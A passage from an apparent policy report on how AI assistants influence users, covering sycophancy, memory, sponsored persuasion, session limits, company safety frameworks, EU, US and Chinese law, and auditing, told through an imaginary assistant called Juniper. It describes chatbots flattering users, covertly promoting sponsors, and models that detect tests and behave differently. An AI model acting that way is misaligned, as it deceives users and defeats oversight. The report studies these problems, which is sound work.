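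An outsider can check for general flattery by sending a product the same questions with and without a wrong belief attached. Standard tests can't replace this check. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, and refused dangerous requests just as often. Juniper could pass all of these standard tests and still agree with a sad user that the earth is flat. Flattery aimed at a small group of users is harder to detect, because the tester would have to resemble one of them.

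### Memory and personalisation

Juniper's memory records what a user believes and what kinds of answers have pleased her. Limits on memory should make it harder to tailor flattery or pressure to her. They can restrict what the software stores, how long it keeps that information, or when it adds old notes to a new conversation.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often became more sycophantic when given material from users' earlier interactions, either as a long conversation or as a short memory profile. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the models often agreed with users more when they had more context or a memory profile, while echoing a user's outlook depended on whether the model could infer it.

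The second pattern suggests a limit that would sacrifice less than deleting everything after thirty days. Juniper could keep a record of a user's nut allergy and delete any record of how she votes. The model should then echo her opinions less, since it would have less to infer them from, but it might still be too agreeable in general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* used invented users to separate the effect of a profile that matches the user from the effect of any personal, social conversation. If friendly chat alone makes a model more agreeable, clearing the profile won't fix that part of the problem until the conversation ends.

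Nobody has shown that a memory limit protects people in ordinary use. The experiments measured what models write, using profiles built by a simple method. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* notes that outside researchers can't study the memory of commercial products directly, because companies don't offer it through the interface researchers use for testing. An auditor could chat with Juniper from test accounts for several weeks and then compare its answers with those from a fresh account. But she would need access to the company's systems to confirm that it had deleted a note rather than just stopped displaying it.

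Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, propose instead that people own the personal context that assistants collect, decide who may use it, and be able to move it to a competing service. This would help a user who stays with Juniper only because it knows her so well. It wouldn't reduce flattery by itself, because the next company could use the same record of her weakness for praise.

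### Short replies and slow replies

Caps on response length limit how many claims a system can show someone before she has time to think about them, and delays should give her that time. Both are part of the software around the model, and an outsider can check them with a word count and a stopwatch.

The slowed AI in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues was also limited to short replies, and there is some reason to doubt that the delay helped. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier findings that well-framed pauses help people tell good advice from bad and rely less on AI. But *Hear You in Silence* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted an algorithm more, and followed its advice more often, when it gave accurate advice slowly. Users may take silence for careful thought, so a 90-second wait before "you were right to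 leave him" could make the flattery more convincing. If so, the short replies accounted for all of the benefit in the debating experiment, and the delay reduced it.

How much harm a length cap does depends on the task. A usable tenancy agreement, for example, wouldn't fit in one sentence. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that longer replies were slightly more accurate, with the error rate falling by 0.32 percentage points for every 100 characters. If length was the cause, cutting 500 characters from an answer would raise the error rate by about 1.6 percentage points. But the participants in the breakup trial asked for shorter replies and fewer questions at a time, so a cap might improve emotional conversations.

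While designing their six frictions, Chen and Gero tried shaking text, random capital letters and nouns replaced by symbols, but dropped them because the replies became too hard to use. They also dropped long waits, which risked feeling like a punishment in a quick exchange. Their 20-word minimum for questions needed an extra check to stop people from padding a short question with repeated words.

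People adapted to the remaining designs, though the same friction could help one writer and obstruct another. One interface answered only with questions, which suits someone exploring an idea more than someone who needs a fact. Another blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard, leaving no hand free to copy the text. The effects on what people remembered were inconsistent. The study was small, so it is more useful for identifying design problems than for measuring benefits, and it didn't test persuasion.

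*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* describes a similar balance in earlier work, where too little friction left people skimming and too much became a burden. The best setting probably differs between discussing a quarrel and working on a spreadsheet. Juniper could apply a cap only when a conversation turns to relationships or politics, but its software would then have to detect those topics, and the auditor would have to check that it did.

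### Breaks and session limits

A break reminder interrupts a long session, and a session limit ends it. Both target how long people use the assistant more than what it tells them. The case for them rests on a link between heavy use and poor well-being. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. OpenAI also analysed over 4 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users, and found that very heavy use went with more signs of dependence.

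Neither result shows that a break would help. The researchers assigned people to voice or text but let them decide how long to stay beyond the five minutes, and people who are becoming lonelier may well talk to a chatbot more. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a more recent experiment by the research network CESifo, which followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. This strengthens the case that the conversations themselves affect loneliness, but the experiment tested an invitation to chat rather than a limit on use.

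The timing of a reminder also matters. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after an hour would hardly ever have appeared. If the harm builds up through short daily chats, Juniper's hourly pop-up will miss it. A weekly total would catch more of it. So would the measures described in Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*, which reports that Drexel University researchers propose usage tracking, emotional check-ins and personal limits for teenagers. The Drexel team has not tested these proposals in a trial.

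The best evidence for such constraints comes from other technology. Chen and Gero's review of earlier research includes goal reminders, time limits and lockouts on phones and social media, which reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. The same measures may work less well in chatbots. Someone scrolling out of habit may welcome an interruption, but someone describing a panic attack probably won't.

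Reminders are a minor inconvenience for most users, but hard limits can seriously disrupt someone who is working or in distress. An outsider can see whether a reminder appears and whether its design encourages users to stay, as ChatGPT's large "keep chatting" button did, but can only tell from the company's usage logs whether anybody takes the break.

### Keeping advertising out of the answer

A page of search results shows adverts in their own place, where users can learn to skip them, but in a conversation with a chatbot the sentence that answers a question may also be an advert. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* warned in 2024 that people would find it hard to tell whether a chatbot had named a product because it was a good answer or because the manufacturer had paid.

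*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Participants chose a book to keep from a catalogue of real Kindle titles, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

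| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

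The last column shows how well people could name the promoted books afterwards, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most people noticed no bias, even when the chatbot openly promoted certain titles. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still influenced far more choices than placement did.

Labels and a warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but this could be due to chance, since the true effect might be anywhere from no fall to a fall of about 12 points. The neutral chatbot also put sponsored books first but described them like any others, and the share who picked one was 34.4 points lower than with the persuading chatbot. This suggests that keeping sponsors out of the instructions of the model that writes the answer is a far more effective constraint. Juniper's maker could sell the first place in a list,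 with a label, without ever giving the model the buyer's name.

The disclosure card in the political experiment halved the effect, but labels did much less here. The card quoted the chatbot's instructions word for word, including the instruction to conceal its goal, while the shop's warning said only that the chatbot would promote some products. People may also resist persuasion about politics more than persuasion about books. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse than the others, so participants who knew about the promotion had little reason to resist it.

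Participants didn't regret their choices much. They could swap the book for $1, and about as many kept it after active persuasion as after a plain search. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them. But the stakes were low. A pension or a course of treatment can be much worse than the alternatives, and the buyer may not find out for years.

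Separation does users little direct harm, though they could lose free access if the company can't earn enough from weaker adverts. The company gives up a lot, since a persuading chatbot more than doubled the number of sponsored choices. A company that broke the rule would also be hard to catch. Users rarely notice the steering, so they won't complain, and Salvi and colleagues point out that such a system is hard to audit without its objectives and logs. An auditor with a list of paying brands could ask the same questions before and after each contract begins and see whether the recommendations change. Without that list, the auditor would have to guess which products to watch.

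### Leaving the chat window

All of these constraints rest on the assumption that people will use AI by talking to it. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) question this assumption. They argue that a search engine shows several sources for the user to compare, while a chatbot usually gives one polished reply that doesn't show what it left out. People bring habits from human conversation, such as assuming that the other party is competent and cooperative. A user who wants to challenge the reply must know how to ask, and may get much the same answer again. Over time, they say, people stop framing problems and weighing evidence for themselves.

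Their main remedy is to build AI into tools with a specific purpose. The user would adjust sliders, fill in a structured query or run a simulation and watch how the output changes. Typed language could remain as an extra. They see steps in this direction in Google's NotebookLM, which works from and cites documents the user uploads, and in Anthropic's Claude Design, where people edit a generated canvas directly. For products that stay conversational, they suggest offering several answers when a question has no single right one.

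Such tools would remove some kinds of influence completely. A slider can't produce messages that plead with a user to stay or tell her that her ex-husband was always jealous. An outsider could also verify the change just by looking at the product.

Ghosh and colleagues make an argument and review other people's research, but they ran no experiment of their own. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of AI in professional work, provides some support. It found that open-ended chat left people to supply their own method, however much they knew about the field, and that participants rarely asked the AI to justify or verify its suggestions. It concludes that designers should use knowledge of the profession to decide what the interface brings up. This evidence is about the quality of work and bears only indirectly on manipulation.

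The book experiment comes closer to a test. People chose sponsored books about as often on the search page as with a neutral chatbot, so conversation alone didn't make the adverts more effective, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did. However, a list of search results gives a model much less opportunity to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Removing the chat would therefore remove an opportunity for manipulation, but companies would still have the motive. They didn't need conversation to make subscriptions hard to cancel or to tune video feeds to keep people watching.

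The obvious reply to Ghosh and colleagues is that people like chatting with software. ChatGPT's popularity suggests that they do, and the participants who chose a book by chat were more satisfied with the experience than those who searched. A chat window can also accept requests its designers didn't foresee, such as a letter to a landlord about a leak, a cat and a missing deposit. Ghosh and colleagues concede that conversation helps language learners, people with certain disabilities and those who struggle with ordinary software, but they object to its becoming the only option.

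Satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit, though. In the book experiment, the people who chatted were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. People also rate flattery highly. Their use of chat shows that they prefer it to the alternatives, but many tasks have few good ones. A fair comparison would need a task-specific tool as capable as the chatbot, and few companies have built one.

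*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps the conversation but gives the user several AI personas with different views. Their disagreement should make her think harder and reduce the chance that she hears only her own opinions. This could work well against one-sided answers. But one company would still design all the personas, and it could make the one that favours its sponsor win the argument.

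### The constraints compared

The table ranks the constraints by how strongly the evidence suggests they reduce unwanted influence. Most rows rest on one or two experiments, so a single good trial could change the order.

| Constraint | Evidence that it works | Cost to users | Verification by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter and slower replies | Strong, but only for the two limits together | High for long tasks, low in casual chat | Easy |
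| Disclosure of persuasive intent | Strong, from one trial that halved the effect | Low | Easy to see, hard to confirm as true |
| Keeping sponsors out of the model's instructions | Fairly strong, from one shopping experiment | Low, unless free access depends on adverts | Hard without company records |
| Less warmth and flattery | Moderate, mostly from tests on models | Moderate, as many people prefer approval | Fairly easy, except for targeted flattery |
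| Limits on memory | Suggestive | High if the limit also removes useful facts | Hard |
| Tools that replace open chat | Mostly argument | High for unusual requests | Easy |
| Breaks and session limits | Weak, from correlations and other kinds of app | Low for reminders, higher for lockouts | Easy to see, but the effect is in usage logs |
| Less human-like display | Weak, with no significant effect of voice in a four-week trial | Moderate | Fairly easy |
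| "Sponsored" labels | Little or no effect in one experiment | Very low | Easy, if the list of sponsors is public |
| AI labels | Good evidence of almost no effect on persuasion | Very low | Easy |

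## What institutional oversight covers and what it misses

A company can add any of these constraints to its product and remove it a week later, unless someone has the authority to prevent the removal. That authority might come from promises AI companies have written for themselves or from laws, most of which took effect in 2025 or 2026.

Suppose the maker of Juniper, an imaginary AI assistant with thirty million users, releases an update that agrees with users slightly more often than the old version did, and ratings rise. Assume that each user brings Juniper one serious decision a year, such as whether to lend a friend money, and that the update raises the share who decide badly from 5% to 5.5%. That is 150,000 extra bad decisions a year. Most of them do the user little harm, and no user who decides badly can tell whether she would have made the same mistake without the update.

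### Company frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework that lists the dangers they test their models for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. These frameworks have not covered persuasion consistently. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical.

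OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, ten days before it released the flattering GPT-4o update. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". The announcement doesn't say which test persuasion failed. Juniper's update would fail at least the last one, since its harm builds up slowly and the maker can withdraw the update. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

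The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had left persuasion off even its list of risks still being researched. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. But OpenAI has a reasonable argument for looking beyond tests of the model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's instructions can change how persuasive it is, so a test before release may reveal little about what someone later gets it to do.

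Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. It sets out levels of danger for the other three but none for manipulation, so there is no defined level of manipulation risk for a model to exceed. It describes OpenAI's approach to manipulation as "exploratory", with a preference for monitoring after release over testing beforehand.

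OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Monitoring can catch outsiders who misuse a product in these ways, but the company made the Juniper update itself. The harm is also too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The 150,000 bad decisions would have to cost almost $7,000 each to reach $1 billion, and they still wouldn't be a single incident.

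OpenAI is preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company announced this after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cyber test, so persuasion may not be a priority in the revision.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Two months later, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed manipulation among Google DeepMind's risk categories but not among OpenAI's. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

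That wording could cover a very persuasive product, but the framework treats manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. A company whose training makes its assistant flatter people isn't a threat actor in the usual sense. The 2026 version added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. These cover weapons and some risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not manipulation, where a lower threshold would be most useful for a case like Juniper's.

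Google DeepMind gives two reasons against costly security for models that reach the manipulation threshold: the harm would come slowly, and society could defend itself. This reasoning makes sense for deciding how heavily to guard a model against theft. It is less reassuring for a product already in daily use, because slow harm is also harder to notice. Another clause lets the company judge that releasing its own model adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. For manipulation, this could make a bad practice easier to accept as it becomes more widespread.

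Still, Google DeepMind has done more public testing than its framework requires. According to King (2026) in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company bases its model tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, and has released the materials so that others can repeat the experiments. King cautions that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. The tests also give the model a side to argue for, whereas Juniper's update agrees with whatever the user already thinks.

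Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for regulators. The risks listed when Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025 didn't include manipulation, but by July 2026 the company's summary of its commitments did. Anthropic gives no reason for the addition, though European rules are a likely one.

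### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion clause bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and has a similar harm test.

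The two sides would dispute whether Juniper's update meets each condition. Nobody at the company chose flattery as a technique, so its lawyers would deny that the update was "purposefully" manipulative. Under the Act's preamble, a provider needn't intend the harm, which helps the users, but intending harm is different from using a purposeful technique. The users would also have to show that they would have decided differently, and the only evidence is statistical.

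Harm is the hardest condition to meet. Hardly any of the 150,000 people suffered significant harm individually. Article 5 also mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator might try adding the small losses together. The company could answer that small losses don't amount to significant harm when added together, and that the preamble protects common and legitimate commercial practices. A court could reasonably accept either argument. The case would be stronger for the few users who lent away their savings on Juniper's encouragement.

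Defenders of the harm test would say that without it the ban would catch ordinary advertising and every pushy salesman who uses software. They seem right to want some limit, since Klenk's broad definition covers even a father who sings to get his toddler to put on a coat. But a limit based on harm to each person excludes, by design, influence that affects many people slightly.

Article 50, on transparency, is easier to apply. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. One line of text at the top of the screen would be enough for Juniper to comply. That label would protect users from mistaking Juniper for a person, but AI labels do almost nothing to reduce persuasion, so Juniper's flattery would work about as well as before.

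The Act also requires the makers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can use a code of practice to show how they comply, but following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the code's text in Zacherl's online reader. Signatories must always assess four risks. One is harmful manipulation, described in the code as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

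This improves on voluntary frameworks, because a company that signs the code can't leave manipulation out. But the company still designs the assessment, and the result may resemble OpenAI's exploratory approach. The duty also depends on the size of the model, and companion apps can run on small models or on a model rented from someone else. An update that makes such an app more flattering might never come up in a systemic-risk assessment.

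### The Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law doesn't depend on the size of the model. A 2005 EU directive bans unfair commercial practices, roughly those that fall short of professional care and distort an average consumer's decisions about buying or using a product. The European Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision, so the directive might apply if Juniper's flattery keeps people paying for a subscription. It is much less likely to cover a loan to a friend, since Juniper isn't selling the loan.

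On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace this directive with the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new law would apply directly in every member state, instead of through 27 national versions, and would add nearly twenty specific duties. It would keep the general ban on unfair practices. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

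Several of the new duties would matter for chatbots. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes rules against interface designs that pressure people into decisions and against personalisation that exploits vulnerable consumers. Such personalisation resembles the targeted flattery that Williams and colleagues produced in their experiment. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports that consumers would also have clear rights when an AI agent shops for them, and that the Commission expects the proposal to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year.

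The European Commission proposes letting users turn off addictive design features, such as endless scrolling and pop-ups that encourage purchases. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who objects that an option hidden in the settings puts the responsibility on users when the design is meant to undermine their choice. Her group wants such features off by default. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, presents the plan as giving consumers more choice and control.

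An off switch suits a feature that people can see and name. Flattery is part of how Juniper writes, so Juniper's maker would have to train or instruct the model differently to offer a plain-spoken mode. Many users would leave that mode off, because people rate approving replies more highly. The argument over defaults therefore matters more for flattery than for scrolling.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes many of the proposal's ideas but questions its scope and coherence. One question it leaves open is whether the proposal would protect people well enough in their dealings with AI agents.

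### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework on catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control, but not manipulation, so Juniper's maker could comply in full without testing for flattery.

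Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and defends the law's narrowness. It argues that the law gives developers flexibility, spares smaller companies and prevents large ones from quietly abandoning their commitments. These are good reasons to keep a law on catastrophes short. They also mean California needs some other law for everyday harm.

SB 243, which took effect on the same day, covers companion chatbots, including those that can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Juniper remembers its users, so it might qualify. Operators must tell people they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind any user they know is a minor to take a break. These reminders, like Juniper's hourly pop-up, would miss harm that builds up through short daily chats. SB 243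 has no rule against flattering an adult.

Washington State's HB 2225 targets "manipulative engagement techniques" and lets people sue over violations, according to *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (Loring, 2026). Loring, a lawyer at the firm Jones Walker, gives the example of a chatbot that mimics a romantic relationship with a minor. A court might see some resemblance in an assistant that flatters a teenager to keep her chatting, but it would have to read the phrase very broadly to include an assistant that tells a 40-year-old his business plan is sound.

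Ambrose (2026) reports in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that state legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, fears a patchwork of state laws that complicates compliance without protecting children. She recommends parental controls, labels on paid content and rules for conversations about suicide. She advises against time limits, warning labels, a ban on targeted advertising and scapegoating sycophancy.

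The evidence for time limits and AI labels is weak, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues give lawmakers good reason to take sycophancy seriously. Parental controls can't help the adults who make up most of Juniper's users. Her preference for labels on paid content looks optimistic given the book experiment.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.ai's maker, to hand over information. The FTC can use such orders to obtain records that outside researchers never see, such as how a company measures engagement, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

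The FTC can also act under Section 5 of its founding law, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Its 1980 policy statement on unfairness is relevant to Juniper because it accepts that a small harm to many people can count as substantial injury. The harm must also be one that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it. Juniper's maker would point to its higher ratings as a benefit. It would also argue that the statement gives little weight to emotional harm. The FTC would therefore do best to focus on the money people lost.

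A deception case might be simpler. Loring warns that companies may face scrutiny if a chatbot misleads users or omits important information about its limits or incentives. If Juniper's maker advertised objective advice but trained it for approval, the FTC could compare the advertising with the training without having to count users' bad decisions.

Congress has considered narrower measures. In April 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications for their children. Ambrose calls the bill flawed but likes its emphasis on parents. It would not address the content of Juniper's replies.

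A federal law might also override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Anthropic argues that Congress should pre-empt state law only if it passes a rigorous regime for catastrophic risks, and only for those risks. That plan would leave laws like HB 2225 in place, but under a broader one, states could lose their chatbot rules without any federal rule on manipulation to replace them.

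### China

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect in July 2026. They target products that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, so they come closer to addressing everyday manipulation than most Western AI laws do. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing products to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or cause addiction. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave.

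The draft also barred providers from using manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. That wording doesn't require significant harm, so it would cover Juniper's update more easily than Article 5 of the AI Act does. The drawback is the discretion it gives officials, because "unreasonable" has no settled meaning and the same draft prohibited content that officials consider a threat to national security. A regulator could use such broad powers to correct an assistant that flatters users, or one whose answers the regulator dislikes.

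### Penalties and enforcement

| Rule | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation) | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 (transparency) | National authorities | €15 million or 3% | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act, duties for the largest models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
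| Digital Fairness Act | National authorities and the Commission | 6%, in large cross-border cases | Proposed November 2026 |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 243 | Users, through lawsuits | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | In force since January 2026 |
| HB 2225 | Includes lawsuits by users | Decided in court | Signed March 2026 |
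| FTC Act, Section 5 | FTC | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it | Chatbot inquiry opened September 2025 |

The penalties are large enough to matter to any company, but the enforcement closest to everyday manipulation has involved social media. In July 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram may have broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, through infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* describes this as background to the Digital Fairness Act. Loring adds that California courts have begun to hold platforms, including Meta and YouTube, liable for harm to mental health.

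These cases show that authorities will act against designs that hold people's attention. But the cases concern features such as autoplay, which anyone with an account can see and a regulator can easily describe. To bring a similar case against Juniper, a regulator would first have to show that the assistant flatters people more than it did before the update.

### Why chatbot influence is hard to audit

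An outsider can open an account on a social network and record what appears, but an auditor of a chatbot needs users to donate conversations or the company to grant access. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls that social media companies could withdraw such access. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising, and in 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers relied on. The Digital Services Act has since given researchers a legal route to platform data in Europe. Belli thinks AI companies are now in the position social media companies were in before the Act.

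Belli points out that under both the AI Act and SB 53, developers largely run their own evaluations, choose the methods and define the harmful behaviour. Juniper's maker could define manipulation as deliberate lying, test for it honestly and publish an excellent score without ever testing for flattery. A regulator could limit this freedom by requiring a common test, and could start from Google DeepMind's published materials. But developers could train their models to pass a fixed test for flattery, and the harmful models that Williams and colleagues trained often did as well as the original on standard tests.

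Small effects require very large samples. Suppose an auditor wants to compare users of the old and new versions of Juniper. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is approximately

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who decide badly. For 5% and 5.5%, this comes to about 31,000 people in each group, and the auditor would have to learn how each person's decision turned out. No collection of donated transcripts is likely to be that large.

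If the maker had reached the same point through ten updates, each raising the share by 0.05 percentage points, an auditor would need about three million people in each group to detect the first one. An auditor who checks each update separately could therefore approve all ten. Comparing the current version with one from a year earlier would work better, if the maker still has the older version.

The company is in a much better position to run the comparison. About 31,000 people are only 0.1% of Juniper's users, and technology companies routinely give different versions to randomly chosen groups, as Han and colleagues did at Meta. A regulator could ask for the results of these trials without reading any conversations. But the trials usually measure ratings and return visits, and the flattering version scores better on both. Somebody would have to require the company to follow up on what users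 decided and whether they regretted it.

More disclosure may not always be enough to oversee AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six cases of AI oversight, from criminal sentencing tools in American courts to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. The sentencing tool COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that its maker keeps secret, so a court order to publish it would solve much of the problem. But recent language models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to their internal workings doesn't remove this difficulty.

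Juniper's flattery probably has more in common with COMPAS. Its maker has the reward signal, the training conversations and the trial results, and an auditor could understand them all if she had the right to see them. That would change if Juniper learned to be frank whenever a conversation looked like a test. Rost's ranking is also tentative, since one person made all the ratings and the most capable systems happen to have the weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show whether oversight fails because the systems are too capable or because the overseers have too little power.

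American medical device regulation is the most encouraging of the cases Rost examines. The Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm and can order a recall. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, none of which used generative AI. Most do one narrow job, such as reading a scan, where doctors can eventually find out whether the answer was right. Advice on a marriage or a career may never have an agreed right answer to check against.

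Suicide risk is hard to measure, even though everyone agrees a chatbot should respond to it. Wrigley and Hanson, of the Future of Privacy Forum, report that many state laws require companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts, but that no method is both widely accepted and consistently accurate outside a clinic. Language models often recognise explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but miss more indirect ones.

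This is worse because the danger is rare. Suppose one in a thousand of Juniper's thirty million users is at risk in a given week, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 27,000 people and wrongly flag almost 300,000, so only about 8% of the people it flagged would be at risk. Offering all of them a helpline number might still be worthwhile, because an unnecessary offer does little harm, but calling an ambulance for all of them would not be.

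Wrigley and Hanson want clearer standards, review by people as well as software, and legal protection for companies that follow an approved method. They also describe a conflict with privacy law. A company has to infer and process very sensitive information to detect a mental health crisis, but privacy rules increasingly require it to collect as little as possible and to ask for consent. An auditor looking for flattery would face the same conflict, because the conversations in which Juniper's agreement does the most damage are often the ones its users would least want a stranger to read.

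## Can a well-governed system manipulate users at scale?

Juniper's maker could publish a safety framework, label Juniper as an AI, file its incident reports on time and pass every test it promised to run. Juniper could meanwhile keep flattering people into slightly worse decisions. The case for taking this possibility seriously in real products has four premises:

1. Widely used AI systems can change what people believe and do by means that weaken their judgement.
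2. Companies' commercial objectives reward some of those means.
3. Existing oversight neither forbids those means nor reliably detects them when the harm is less than severe.
4. So many people use these systems that even a low rate of influence affects a large number of them.

If all four are true, a company can satisfy everyone with authority over it and still manipulate many people. Showing that this has actually happened would require evidence about a particular product, and the best-documented candidate is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

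### Influence that weakens judgement

The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that chatbots weaken judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models changed people's minds most when they supplied facts and evidence. Someone who changes her mind because she learned something from a chatbot is still using her judgement. In the Google DeepMind experiments on public policy, instructing a model to manipulate didn't make it more persuasive.

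Those models were arguing for a position, whereas an everyday assistant may simply agree with what its user already thinks. Such agreement seems to weaken judgement. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a model's approval made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel.

The effects of single conversations in these experiments were modest, and the evidence of severe harm comes mostly from journalists. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In another conversation, ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet and advised him to warn national security agencies.

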